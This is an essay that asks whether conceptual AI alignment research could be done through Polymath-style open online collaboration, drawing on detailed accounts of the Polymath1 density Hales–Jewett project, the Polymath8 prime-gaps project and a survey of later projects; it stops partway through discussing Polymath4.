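# Whether conceptual alignment problems share the structure that made Polymath succeed

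## The question and the two kinds of research it compares

A Polymath project is an open online collaboration in which people work on one mathematical problem through many short public contributions. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers started the first one on his blog on 27 January 2009. Over the next 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, and on 10 March Gowers announced that he was confident the participants had found a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics. He and the physicist Michael Nielsen described the project that October in a *Nature* article, which Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009) excerpted at length. They expected the method to spread to fields such as theoretical physics and computer science, which work with information that anyone can share online.

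AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Much of this work is experimental, but one part relies mainly on argument, definition and proof, and its materials are as easy to share as a mathematician's. The question is whether many people could work together on the problems in that part through short public comments, as Gowers's participants worked on a theorem, or whether progress depends on one researcher's changing view of what the problem is.

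### What Gowers proposed

Very large collaborations in mathematics already existed in 2009. Gowers mentioned the classification of finite simple groups and the search for new largest primes on thousands of idle PCs. In a post that Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* quotes and annotates, he asked whether a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks" was best left to one, two or three people. He suggested a forum where anybody with anything to say about the problem could say it briefly. The division of labour in Polymath therefore had to emerge from the conversation rather than being set in advance. Nielsen observed that it emerges in much the same way among programmers on an open-source project. Some later projects did begin with a partial division. For example, the mathematician Terence Tao's *Polymath proposal* listed somewhat independent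 sub-projects for a collaboration on gaps between primes.

Gowers did not know whether a large group would do better, but he gave three reasons why it might. First, solving a problem sometimes takes luck, and the more people think about it, the more likely it is that one of them gets lucky. Second, people know different things, including small tricks that are hard to describe in general terms. One participant may recognise at once that a proposed lemma is false, while somebody working alone could take weeks or months to find out. Third, researchers differ in temperament. Some like to throw out ideas and others like to criticise them or work out the details, so a large group would let each person specialise. The first two advantages depend on recognition, since a lucky idea helps the group only if other people can tell it is good.

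The post ended with twelve ground rules, which Gowers called guesses. Comments were to be short and as easy to understand as possible. Undeveloped ideas were welcome, even ones likely to be wrong, and anyone who saw a flaw was to point it out politely. Participants were to resist going away to think and coming back with polished results. Even someone convinced that two weeks of private work would answer a question was to explain why and let the group try first. Gowers hoped that every big idea could be broken down into a sequence of small ones, so that the big idea would eventually become obvious. Detailed technical work was acceptable if its author announced it beforehand and others wanted it. Ideally, it would produce a module, a short statement that others could use without understanding its proof.

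The ban on private work was the hardest rule to keep in full. The polymath blog's *General polymath rules*, the standing guidelines for later projects, acknowledge that deep thought or long computation away from the blog will sometimes be the best way forward, especially late in a project. They ask people to announce such work and report back. They also describe the ideal comment as a "quantum of progress", which contains a non-trivial insight and stops where another person could take over. The insight may be the discovery that an approach fails.

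Data from open-source software give another reason for caution about small contributions. Nielsen cited a study in which the number of contributions that change *l* lines of code is proportional to *l* to the power −1.13, so one-line changes are the most common. But the total number of lines from contributions of size *l* falls only as *l* to the power −0.13, so each doubling of size accounts for about 1.8 times as many lines as the doubling below it. Most of the code therefore comes from large contributions. Nielsen guessed that small ones matter for momentum and morale. Lines of code are a poor measure of ideas, and a single short remark can redirect a proof, so the figures do not refute Gowers's hope. They do suggest that a lively thread of short comments is weak evidence that those comments produced the progress.

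Gowers doubted that many people would share good ideas about the Riemann hypothesis, then the most prized open problem in mathematics, or that anybody would bother with a very minor and specialised problem. Both doubts are about motive, and Nielsen thought the first was temporary, because people might share ideas on famous problems too if hiring committees came to value a good blog comment. Tao gave a different reason in Scientific American's *Project Polymath*. Famous conjectures have long histories, and the experts already know which approaches fail, so a crowd has less to contribute. He thought Polymath was better suited to tasks such as devising a chess algorithm that works without brute-force calculation, a less clearly defined goal than proving a theorem. The polymath blog (2009) added that a project should not push aside research somebody already had under way, such as a graduate student's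 thesis.

### Alignment and its conceptual part

Alignment researchers distinguish between experimental and conceptual work. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) classed as applied the experiments that test ideas about alignment and the adaptation of existing fields such as deep learning. He classed as conceptual both "deconfusion", which means clarifying notions such as deception or power-seeking, and the search for solutions to the problems this reveals. Conceptual alignment research, then, mainly uses argument, definition and proof, rather than experiments on models, to work out how to make AI systems pursue intended goals.

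In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead calls research conceptual when people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, without experiments or formal methods. This definition excludes mathematics, because people have a good record of judging whether a proof is correct. It also excludes Einstein's work on relativity, because physicists could test it, even though that work was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense.

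That definition leaves out checkable work, so it would prejudge whether others can check the steps of conceptual work, which is one of the things the comparison with Polymath is meant to find out. The boundary is also hard to maintain. Carlsmith's own examples of conceptual alignment research include a 2016 attempt by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues to formalise reasoning under logical uncertainty, which contains many theorems. Anybody with the training can check the theorems, but people have to argue about whether the formal definition captures what matters about a real AI system.

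Philosophy is narrower than conceptual research in either sense. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, has in mind extending human concepts, such as honesty or manipulation, to unfamiliar cases, and thinks some of those extensions may have no objectively correct answer. People collaborating on such a question would lack a proof technique and might also have no correct answer to converge on. Much conceptual alignment research is about questions that do have answers, so it would be a mistake to judge all of it by that example.

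Agent foundations is the study of how idealised agents reason, decide, and model a world that contains them. It aims to supply the theory that alignment lacks. One of its questions is how confident a reasoner should be about a mathematical fact it has not had time to work out. For example, the definition of π settles whether some very remote digit is a 7, so a reasoner that perfectly obeyed the ordinary rules of probability would have to give that claim probability 1 or 0. A machine with limited computing time cannot do that. It has to act on a probability in between, perhaps 1/10, and it needs a sound way to revise that probability as it computes.

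Puzzles like this are indirectly linked to safe AI. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained in the discussion below adamShimi's post that MIRI's researchers had tried to sketch how to align an advanced AI system and immediately ran into difficulties with self-reference and counterfactuals. He did not expect the eventual solution to look like decision theory. He saw the confusion as a sign that researchers did not yet understand the problem well enough to search effectively for a solution, just as someone who cannot say whether chess is computable is badly placed to look for a good chess program.

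*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes a field that studies a real-world phenomenon by almost exclusively mathematical methods, while its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. The participants in Gowers's 2009 project, by contrast, knew from the first day what they had to prove. Gowers also distinguished his experiment from the n-Category Café, a blog he considered an excellent example of collaborative mathematics, because the blog served an entire research programme and he wanted to attack one problem. Agent foundations as a whole is also a programme, so only particular questions within it could be candidates for a Polymath project.

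The other main case is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including where humans cannot check the answer. The problem arises because powerful models may know things they do not say, as Arb Research put it in a review of technical AI safety.

### The argument and its rival

Gowers's rules make sense only for problems of a certain kind. People can correct one another's half-formed ideas if they start with a shared language of definitions, techniques and standards of correct reasoning. Each contribution also has to be a checkable step, which others can confirm or refute without relying on its author's judgement. Breaking a problem down helps if the smaller problems are faithful, meaning that solving one counts as progress on the original. A discussion can stay focused while its framing is stable. The framing is the choice of objects,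 assumptions and success conditions that turns a concern into a particular problem. Finally, there has to be a target, a stated condition by which anyone competent can tell whether the problem has been solved.

Gowers noticed several of these features in March 2009, when he compared a long proof to a complex piece of software. Both have a clearly defined goal, consist of strings in a formal language that obey certain rules, and often split into parts that people can treat as black boxes. Nielsen quotes the comparison in *On scaling up the Polymath project*. The argument for applying the method to alignment has four steps.

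1. The successful Polymath projects succeeded because their problems had a clear target, a shared language, checkable steps, faithful subproblems and a stable framing.
2. Conceptual alignment problems have these properties too.
3. A method that succeeds because a problem has certain properties will tend to succeed on other problems that have them.
4. So the Polymath method should carry over to conceptual alignment research.

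A pessimist accepts the first step and reverses the others: conceptual alignment problems lack at least one of the properties, the method fails without it, and so the method should not carry over. The hopeful version treats the properties as sufficient, so a Polymath project that had them all and still stalled would count against it. A counterexample to the pessimistic version, which treats at least one property as necessary, would be a group that succeeded without that property. Both versions depend on the first premise, a causal claim that rests on a small number of successes, which could have other explanations. Days after Gowers's post, Nielsen remarked that successful open collaborations always have somebody at the centre who spends a great deal of time building and maintaining the community. If that person's work made the difference, the structure of the problem explains less than the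 argument implies.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, supports the second premise. The team sketches safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, to find gaps in existing approaches. It expects many of these gaps to be well-defined subproblems in established fields such as theoretical computer science. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the team can then work on subproblems in parallel and judge the solutions by proof as well as by experiment. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda cites the concept of entropy, which made information theory far more tractable, and suggests that formalising other intuitive concepts could do the same for AI security.

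However, this is a plan for handing out pieces, the model Gowers set aside. Success would show that some alignment concerns have faithful subproblems, but not whether an unplanned public conversation is a good way to find or solve them.

The pessimist can point to how people in the field describe it. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, and sees far more persistent disagreement there than in the empirical sciences. An introductory guide, Moonshot Alignment Program's *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, describes the field as highly fragmented. In 2021 adamShimi wrote that conceptual work relied on a trickle of newcomers who had struggled with the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, for long enough to have an idea of what was going on. These are impressions, and the nature of the problems may not be what causes the disagreement,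 fragmentation or shortage of newcomers. adamShimi also noted that machine-learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual work, which would keep people away even if the problems suited collaboration well.

The rival claim is that while the objects of a field are unsettled, most of the work is finding the right problem to pose. Researchers judge which definitions are promising by their sense of what is wrong with the existing formulations, which is large, keeps changing, and can only partly be put into words. A short comment leaves that sense out, so readers who try to improve the comment may be answering a different question. A group that fixes the framing early may choose the wrong one, but if everyone can revise it, their contributions stop building on one another. Under Gowers's rules, for example, the project would need widespread agreement to change track, though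 he noted that individual mathematicians do so all the time. He had also done much of the framing before anyone else joined, by choosing the problem, writing the background, and describing a preliminary idea and where it got stuck.

Accounts of how conceptual researchers work give this some support. Altair describes spending days reading mathematics books, pacing, and trying to formulate and prove theorems, guided throughout by beliefs about how the ideas might one day apply to reality. adamShimi treats a mathematical model as a tool for clarifying an intuition, and thinks even a good model may need revision. Judea Pearl's theory of causality is a standard example of making a muddled subject clear, but adamShimi reads Garrabrant's later work on "finite factored sets" as casting doubt on some of the theory's assumptions.

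Altair's favoured comparison is with Alan Turing, whose 1936 paper helped define computation in a way that later researchers could build on without going back to experiments. A critic in the discussion below the essay objected that computation may be exceptional, far easier to formalise than most things that make intuitive sense. This objection applies to solitary research as well as collaboration, because if agency has no comparably clean definition, a researcher working alone may keep reframing the problem without ever reaching one.

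None of this shows that the work has to depend on one person. Altair lists intensive interaction with other researchers as one source of understanding, and hopes agent foundations will have as many people as nuclear physics or cosmology once had. The strong version of the rival claim is that conceptual progress depends on a single evolving view at every stage. A weaker version is that only the choice of framing depends on such a view, and others can take over afterwards. Someone who holds the weaker version could still propose a Polymath project on whatever problem emerges. The polymath blog's rules allow for something more ambitious, since they mention collaboratively formulating conjectures as one form a future project might take.

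## How two successful Polymath projects worked

Polymath1 and Polymath8, two of the clearest Polymath successes, had quite different goals. In Polymath1, as Gowers's first project was later called, participants looked for a new proof of a known theorem. In Polymath8, they worked in 2013 and 2014 to lower a bound on the gaps between prime numbers. Participants in both wrote under the collective name D.H.J. Polymath, whose initials stand for density Hales–Jewett.

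### The theorem and why it needed another proof

The density Hales–Jewett theorem is about words. An alphabet of 1, 2 and 3 has nine words of length two, which fit into a 3-by-3 grid if the first letter gives the row and the second gives the column. A combinatorial line comes from a pattern containing at least one wildcard, x. Setting every x to 1, then to 2, then to 3 produces the three words of the line. The pattern 2x gives the row 21, 22, 23; x2 gives the column 12, 22, 32; and xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The grid has seven such lines: three rows, three columns and one diagonal. The other diagonal, 13, 22, 31, does not count, because its first letter rises while its second falls.

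A set with no complete line must omit at least one word from each of the three rows, so it can contain at most six of the nine words. Omitting 11, 22 and 33 achieves this maximum, because it removes a word from every row, every column and the diagonal.

The count soon becomes difficult as words get longer. *Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers* (Polymath, 2010) gives maximums of 18 out of 27, 52 out of 81, 150 out of 243 and 450 out of 729. These proportions fall only from 67 to 62 per cent. By the theorem, they nevertheless tend to zero as the words get longer, and the same is true for an alphabet of any size. The fall is very slow, and among words of length 99, some set with no line still contains at least a third of all the words.

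Combinatorial lines matter partly because they correspond to evenly spaced numbers. If the alphabet is 0, 1 and 2, and each word is read as a number in base three, the pattern x1x gives 010, 111 and 212, which are 3, 13 and 23. Because of this correspondence, the theorem implies Szemerédi's theorem, a central result of combinatorics. By Szemerédi's theorem, if N is large enough, any set containing a fixed proportion of the numbers from 1 to N contains an evenly spaced sequence of a chosen length. Tao told other participants that this implication was part of the appeal, according to Healthy Algorithms' *Gowers's Polymath Experiment* (2009). He and Ben Green had used Szemerédi's theorem as a key tool in proving that the primes contain evenly spaced sequences of any length.

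Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson proved the density Hales–Jewett theorem in 1991 using ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems that change over time. *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009) gave two reasons for wanting another proof. The ergodic argument relied on the axiom of choice, so it could not show, even in principle, how long the words must be before a line becomes unavoidable. Mathematicians had also learned something from each of the four main approaches to Szemerédi's theorem, so a fifth seemed worth having.

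### From Gowers's idea to a proof

Gowers chose a problem that he was fairly sure had a solution. Rehmeyer's *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (2010) explains that mathematicians had already found combinatorial proofs of closely related theorems, so this theorem probably had one too. He opened the discussion on 1 February with 38 brief observations, according to Nielsen's *Introduction to the Polymath Project and “Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers”*. Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration* reports that he had a preliminary idea for a proof but had never managed to complete it or to convince himself that it was fatally flawed. The aim was only to make this approach work for a three-letter alphabet, or to explain why it probably would not.

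The idea came from graph theory. A graph is a set of points, with edges joining some pairs of them. The triangle removal lemma is, roughly, that a graph with few triangles for its size can be made triangle-free by deleting a small number of edges. Mathematicians had used the lemma to prove a related theorem about patterns in a square grid. Gowers hoped to represent a set of words as a graph whose triangles corresponded to combinatorial lines. Such graphs have too few edges for the standard lemma to help, so the group would have needed a new version.

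The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) reports that the first replies came from the mathematician József Solymosi, the Arizona high-school teacher Jason Dyer, and Tao. Within 24 hours, six people had posted 24 comments. Four days into the project, Tao started a second discussion on his blog about the largest line-free sets for short words. This became a sub-project with its own paper.

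The main group soon looked beyond Gowers's approach, and the project's aim widened to finding any combinatorial proof. The Polymath wiki, where participants collected definitions and partial results, lists eight possible starting points. After threads on triangle removal and on ways of measuring how random a set looks, participants opened one on possible strategies and another as a reading seminar. They eventually settled on a density-increment argument, a technique Klaus Roth pioneered in the 1950s.

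A density-increment argument starts from the assumption that a set contains a proportion δ of all words but no line. The task is to find a smaller space of the same kind within the original, where the set contains at least a proportion δ + *c* of the words, for some positive *c* that depends only on δ. The set still has no line in the smaller space, so the same argument applies again. If each round gained at least one percentage point, for example, a set that started at 10 per cent would exceed 100 per cent after 91 rounds, which is impossible. So if the original space is large enough to allow that many rounds, the set must contain a line.

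Finding the smaller space in one step is usually too hard, so the participants split the problem in two. They first had to show that a line-free set is unusually dense inside some larger set with a simple description. They then had to divide that larger set into smaller copies of the original space. In at least one of those copies, the line-free set must be at least as dense as it is on average across them. These were faithful subproblems because solving both would give the density increment. One outline of this approach failed. On the wiki, participants described a second outline as apparently sound but in need of more checking.

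Gowers announced on 10 March that the step from three letters to any number of letters had been straightforward. This was a surprise, because in all four earlier approaches to Szemerédi's theorem, going from sequences of three numbers to longer ones had created serious new difficulties. The group could not fully explain why this proof was different. The proof also gave the first explicit answer to how long the words must be, though it is enormous. For three letters, it is a tower of 2s whose height grows in proportion to 1/δ². A tower of height four is 65,536, and a tower of height five has nearly 20,000 digits.

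Writing up the proof took much longer than finding it. Polymath posted the first version of the paper on 20 October, more than seven months after the announcement, and a revision the following February. The argument was scattered across hundreds of comments, as Scientific American noted, so somebody had to reassemble it.

### What the comments were like

In *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions’*, the sociologist Barany (2010) reviewed the comments, many of which were about keeping the conversation in order. Gowers numbered the comments so that later ones could refer to them. On 24 February he wrote, "Got it! Details below in an hour's time (after my lecture)", and added that the details would be comment 812 if nobody else posted first. On 2 February, when the blog software turned a number into a smiling face in sunglasses, the commenter explained that it "is supposed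 to be a forty-eight". On 23 February, another participant joked about Gowers and Tao that "it's awfully tough to keep up with a certain pair of powerhouses".

Such remarks show how quickly participants could share unfinished thoughts, even ones that contained no mathematics. Gowers told Rehmeyer that he sometimes posted questions before going to bed and woke to find that someone in the United States had answered them. He also thought, as he had before the project, that a group abandons bad ideas sooner than somebody working alone.

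A conjecture from Tao's sub-project shows how a small step could settle a question. It weighted words by group. Words with the same letters in a different order, such as 12 and 21, form a group, and each word in a group of two counts as one half. Participants conjectured that no line-free set could weigh more than the heaviest line-free set made of whole groups. They called this "hyper-optimistic" because proving it would also have proved the main theorem.

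For two-letter words over a four-letter alphabet, the heaviest line-free set made of whole groups weighs 7. The participants found a set of twelve words that contains no line and weighs 7.5:

11, 12, 13, 21, 23, 24, 32, 33, 34, 41, 42, 44.

Anyone can check this in a few minutes. The words 11, 33 and 44 count as one each, and the other nine count as a half each. Every row, every column and the main diagonal lacks at least one word. The conjecture therefore fails for four letters, regardless of who proposed the counterexample. The three-letter case was still open at the time of the 2010 paper.

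Participants could judge such steps because they had a shared language. Barany points out that Gowers's opening posts set out a working notation from the fields in which he and many other participants worked, so people who joined later were unlikely to invent a competing one. The format also favoured ideas that people could explain tolerably well in a comment. Barany thinks other approaches were at risk simply because they were hard to communicate.

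Gowers had hoped for a solution with "no single individual having to think all that hard", but this did not happen. Ryan O'Donnell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Rehmeyer that he had to think for four or five hours a day to find one small idea or question. About six people did most of the later work. Gowers, quoted by Nielsen, said he had not foreseen that "even to make a small contribution one must understand the big picture". He was not sure whether this was true of all large mathematical collaborations or only a result of how he had organised this one.

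### Polymath8 and the production line

Polymath8 suggests that a project's organisation, or at least its problem, makes a difference. In May 2013 the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. Nobody had previously proved any finite bound without relying on an unproved assumption. The twin prime conjecture is that the smallest such bound is 2. Zhang wrote that his bound was not the best possible and left improving it to others.

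The bound depends on a list of whole numbers called an admissible tuple. A list is admissible if, for every prime *p*, its members miss at least one of the possible remainders on division by *p*. The list (0, 2, 6) is admissible, but (0, 2, 4) is not, because its members leave every possible remainder on division by 3 (0, 2 and 1). So one of the numbers *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 4 is always a multiple of 3.

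Zhang showed that for any admissible list with 3,500,000 members, there are infinitely many numbers *n* such that adding *n* to every member gives at least two primes. Those two primes are no further apart than the list's first and last members. The participants could therefore lower the bound, which they called *H*, by finding a narrower admissible list with the same number of members, *k*, or by proving Zhang's theorem for a smaller *k*, since shorter lists can be narrower.

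*The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014), a collection of first-hand accounts, describes how the project grew out of improvements by people who had not planned to collaborate. A week after Zhang's preprint appeared, Mark Lewko remarked on a mathematics website that replacing one crude estimate lowered the bound to 63,374,611. Tim Trudgian then reduced it to 59,874,594 in a short preprint, and Scott Morrison reduced it to 59,470,640 in a blog post. Others added improvements below Morrison's post, and in June the participants decided to treat that post as the beginning of a Polymath project. They set out to understand Zhang's argument as well as to lower *H*.

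The early gains came from the first two pages of Zhang's paper. As the participants read further, they learned where the figure of 3,500,000 came from and started to reduce it. Tao recalls that the project had three parts at first and five by the second week of June. He described them as "a sort of factory production line".

| Group | Task | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Type I and II estimates | Improve two of the three technical estimates behind Zhang's proof, mostly by standard methods | Stronger estimates, for the combinatorics group |
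| Type III estimates | Improve the third estimate, which used deeper results related to algebraic geometry | A stronger estimate, for the combinatorics group |
| Combinatorics | Combine the three estimates | A stronger statement of how evenly primes fall into arithmetic progressions |
| Sieve | Turn that statement into a theorem about admissible lists | A smaller *k* |
| Prime tuples | Find the narrowest admissible list with *k* members | A lower *H* |

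Each group passed on a result that the next could use without knowing how it was obtained. The people searching for narrow lists, for example, needed only the current value of *k* from the sieve group. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, whose expertise lay elsewhere, joined because this search was an almost self-contained problem of a kind he knew how to tackle. Participants later automated much of the process. A few lines of code turned better estimates into a new *k*, and a database supplied the narrowest known list for it.

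One handover was under way when cp4space's *Down to 285278* (2013) appeared on 9 June. The bound was 285,278, and somebody had proposed that *k* could be as low as 10,719. A list of that size with a width of 108,514 was already available, so the bound would fall to 108,514 once others confirmed that *k*.

Confirming results was an obstacle. The day-by-day table in the Polymath wiki's *Bounded gaps between primes* marks unconfirmed values with question marks. On 10 June it lists an unconfirmed *k* of 23,283 from Gergely Harcos and a commenter called v08ltu. They controlled an error more efficiently by using the observation that "numbers with no small prime factor are usually coprime", meaning that two such numbers rarely share a factor. The next day's entry reports a problem with the calculation. On 12 June Tao and v08ltu had a version that avoided the problem and gave 22,951, and Harcos reduced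 this to 22,949. Over the same three days, *H* fell from 285,210 to 249,180.

Mathematicians outside the project also made important contributions. Early in June János Pintz posted a preprint that optimised all of Zhang's numerical constants. Within a day or two, participants had checked it, corrected some arithmetic and used it to improve their own figures by what Tao, in a comment on the polymath blog, called "a factor of seven or so". Later, *k* fell to around 6,000, small enough that an error term everyone had been able to ignore began to matter. Pintz found a way to nearly eliminate it, and *k* dropped to about 5,000. Étienne Fouvry, Emmanuel Kowalski, Philippe Michel and Paul Nelson supplied a simpler and stronger treatment of the Type III estimates. Michel doubted that they would have published such a technical improvement without the project.

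By the end of June *k* was below 1,000 and *H* below 7,000. The first phase ended with *k* = 632 and *H* = 4,680. The paper combining all the arguments ran to 163 pages, about three times the length of Zhang's. Tao was surprised by the length, because the division of labour had meant nobody had to absorb the whole argument during the research.

Modules let people contribute without understanding the whole proof, but somebody still has to check that the pieces fit. Wouter Castryck, who had worked on the narrow lists, was uncomfortable being a co-author of a proof he did not understand in every detail. Kowalski checked the entire draft line by line and found one minor mathematical mistake, and the referees then found a few more slips. He thought this was remarkably few, but warned that a similar paper could have serious errors if loosely organised authors wrote separate sections without a strong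 coordinator like Tao.

### Maynard's simpler method

In late October, while the participants were proofreading, James Maynard of Oxford announced a bound of 700, which he soon lowered to 600. He had read some of the project's posts but had not taken part, and had tried to avoid working on anything too close to it. He had returned to an idea from several months earlier for modifying the sieve, the part of the argument that detects primes, and saw how to get past the obstacle that had stopped him. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions, but without the same numerical results.

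Maynard's method worked without the new estimates of how evenly primes are distributed among arithmetic progressions, which had been the hardest part of both Zhang's work and the project's. It also gave bounds on how closely three or more primes can cluster, which the earlier methods could not. Project participant Pace Nielsen, of Brigham Young University, thought the improved sieve was one of the most important advances in analytic number theory of the past half-century.

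The scores are a poor measure of how much Maynard's step mattered. The project had cut Zhang's bound by a factor of about 15,000, and Maynard cut the project's bound by a factor of less than eight, yet Maynard's step changed how people approached the problem. Participants could see from the falling number that they were getting closer to the target, but not whether a better method existed.

The group did not produce Maynard's method through its public exchange of comments, which gives some support to the view that conceptual progress depends on one researcher's changing idea of a problem. The support for the strong version of that view is weak, because two people reached the method independently and one of them was leading the collaboration. The question also stayed the same throughout, so the participants could see at once that 600 was a better answer than 4,680 and build on the advance.

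The Polymath8 participants agreed with Maynard to publish separately and then work together on a second phase, Polymath8b. They found it difficult to improve the main bound by combining his sieve with the project's earlier estimates, so they concentrated on an optimisation problem at the centre of his method. By making his code faster and running it on more powerful computers, they lowered the bound from 600 to 300, and further refinements brought it to 246.

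They also asked how low the bound could go assuming an unproved conjecture about the distribution of primes. Maynard's figure under such an assumption was 12. To reach 8, using the four-member list (0, 2, 6, 8), they needed a measure of the sieve's efficiency to exceed 2. It rose to 1.845, then 1.937, then 1.951, but for several weeks they could not get it past 2. A new trick raised it to 2.018 by allowing a wider choice of functions, with a small loss elsewhere, but it required a stronger version of the conjecture. Similar work on three-member lists brought the bound down to 6, the width of (0, 2, 6). Sieve methods alone cannot go lower because of a known obstacle, the parity barrier. Pace Nielsen realised that a construction the group was attempting would have broken this barrier, so it could not work. His comment led the experts to study the limitation formally.

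By early May 2014, further progress on the unconditional bound seemed to need enormous amounts of computation, and the participants decided to stop at 246.

### Which problems the participants thought suitable

In the Polymath retrospective, Sutherland gave four reasons why he thought this problem had suited the format. The problem was famous, which made recruitment easy. It had a clear goal and a measure of progress. It split into largely independent subproblems, so one could advance while another was stuck. And the project had a leader who understood it as a whole and was good at organising people. He did not think a project needed all four, but he judged that "at least in this case, they were sufficient".

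One project that had all four features and succeeded cannot show that all four mattered, or that nothing else did. Another possible factor is that Zhang's argument had plenty of room for improvement. He said so in his paper, and people were finding improvements before the project began.

Maynard also mentioned the clear goals and the modular problem, but he credited the participants' openness and friendliness too. He had posted half-formed ideas, some of which he later thought rather stupid, and believed they were more useful than finished ones would have been a few days later. Harcos once posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false, and did not regret it. Both accepted public mistakes in order to work quickly. Such mistakes do less harm when a problem has checkable steps, since others can find them before building much on them.

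Tao emphasised that *H* was a simple statistic that outsiders could follow, and was not sure future projects would have anything similar. The statistic also affected his own work. He had meant to return to a research project that would take months or years, but ten minutes on prime gaps offered a chance at a world record, however brief. Kowalski found it hard to follow a free-for-all blog discussion for more than a few days, and thought Polymath in practice had been closer to an ordinary collaboration that anyone could join than to the mass effort Gowers had imagined.

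### What the two projects had in common

Both projects had the five properties in the argument for applying Polymath to alignment, although their framing was less rigid than the word "stable" suggests. Participants changed their methods and ambitions, but they did not have to renegotiate the definition of a combinatorial line or a prime gap. Both projects also had good evidence from the start that progress was possible, an advantage the argument leaves out. Leading mathematicians spent months coordinating the work on each project.

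Only Polymath8 had a numerical score for its main goal and a clear division of labour. Polymath1 succeeded without them, so neither is necessary, though they may explain why specialists could contribute more easily to Polymath8 without following the whole project.

| Candidate property | Polymath1 | Polymath8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear target | A combinatorial proof of a known theorem | A proof of any lower value of *H*, with no fixed end point |
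| Shared language | Combinatorics, with notation from Gowers's opening posts | Analytic number theory, with Zhang's paper as the common text |
| Checkable steps | Proofs and explicit counterexamples | Proofs and repeatable calculations |
| Faithful subproblems | The two halves of the density increment | Better estimates, smaller *k*, narrower lists |
| Stable framing | Same theorem, but a different method and eventually any alphabet | Same question, but a different method after Maynard |
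| Early evidence that progress was possible | The theorem was true, and similar ones had combinatorial proofs | Zhang's argument had obvious room for improvement |
| Expert coordination | Gowers and Tao | Mainly Tao |
| Clean division of labour | No: contributors needed the big picture | Yes: five groups exchanging modules |
| Numerical score | None for the main proof | *H*, with *k* as an intermediate score |

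## What the stalled projects and the participation records show

To test whether the five properties credited for the success of Polymath1 and Polymath8 were enough, one has to look at projects that had the same properties and stalled, because the two successes alone cannot show this.

### Sixteen projects

Gil Kalai, a mathematician who posts news of Polymath projects on the polymath blog, counted 16 formal projects in *Ten Years of Polymath* (2019). The Polymath wiki lists the same 16, the last of which began in April 2018. It also lists four "mini-polymaths", in which people worked on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

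Sources differ on how many Polymath projects led to published papers. The wiki lists published results for Polymath1, 4, 8 and 14. Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021) write in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* that six projects led to a peer-reviewed paper under the collective name, but they analyse only five (1, 4, 5, 8 and 15). The two lists together contain six projects, but Polymath5's results were published in a paper by Tao alone, which leaves five projects with a peer-reviewed paper of their own.

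| Project | Year | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2009 | New proof and bounds for density Hales–Jewett | Published |
| 2 | 2009 | Whether "explicitly defined" Banach spaces must contain certain standard spaces | – |
| 3 | 2010 | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | – |
| 4 | 2009 | Finding primes without using randomness | Partial result published |
| 5 | 2010 | Erdős discrepancy problem | Stalled; Tao used its results in 2015 |
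| 6 | 2011 | Better bounds for Roth's theorem | – |
| 7 | 2012 | Hot Spots conjecture for acute triangles | – |
| 8 | 2013 | Smaller gaps between primes | Published |
| 9 | 2013 | Gowers's approach to complexity bounds | One of its main hopes proved false |
| 10 | 2015 | Better bounds for the sunflower lemma | – |
| 11 | 2016 | Frankl's union-closed conjecture | Ended in January 2017 |
| 12 | 2017 | Rota's conjecture | – |
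| 13 | 2017 | Intransitive dice | One main question settled |
| 14 | 2017 | Classifying homogeneous norms on groups | Solved in five days; published |
| 15 | 2018 | Upper bound on the de Bruijn–Newman constant | Published |
| 16 | 2018 | Simpler proof of a bound in the Hadwiger–Nelson problem | – |

A dash means that the wiki gives no outcome, which is only weak evidence of failure. For example, the wiki gives no outcome for Polymath13, but Kalai's *Polymath 13* (2017) reported that the project's participants had settled one of their major objectives. They were studying sets of dice in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

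A clear target, a shared language and checkable steps cannot explain why some Polymath projects succeeded and others did not. Polymath11, for example, tried to prove Frankl's conjecture, but its participants stopped after a year without a proof. The conjecture concerns finite collections of sets in which the union of any two sets also belongs to the collection. It states that, apart from a trivial exception, some element belongs to at least half of the sets. An undergraduate can understand this, and specialists could check a proof as they checked the results on prime gaps.

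Working on a problem where small gains counted may have helped some groups, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Participants in Polymath8 and Polymath15 were trying to lower a number, so any reduction was a result. Polymath6 and Polymath10 also had bounds to improve, but neither led to a collective paper. Polymath14 had no number to improve, and its participants solved their problem in five days.

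### Stalling with a clear target

A computer can find a large prime quickly by picking numbers of the right size at random and testing each one. Polymath4 participants wanted a method that did not depend on luck. The fastest method proven to always work took roughly as many steps as the square root of the prime, or about 10⁵⁰ steps for a prime of 100 digits. During the project, Tao reported on the polymath blog that the group had one promising approach to breaking this "square root barrier". Individual components broke the barrier, but the whole procedure did not.

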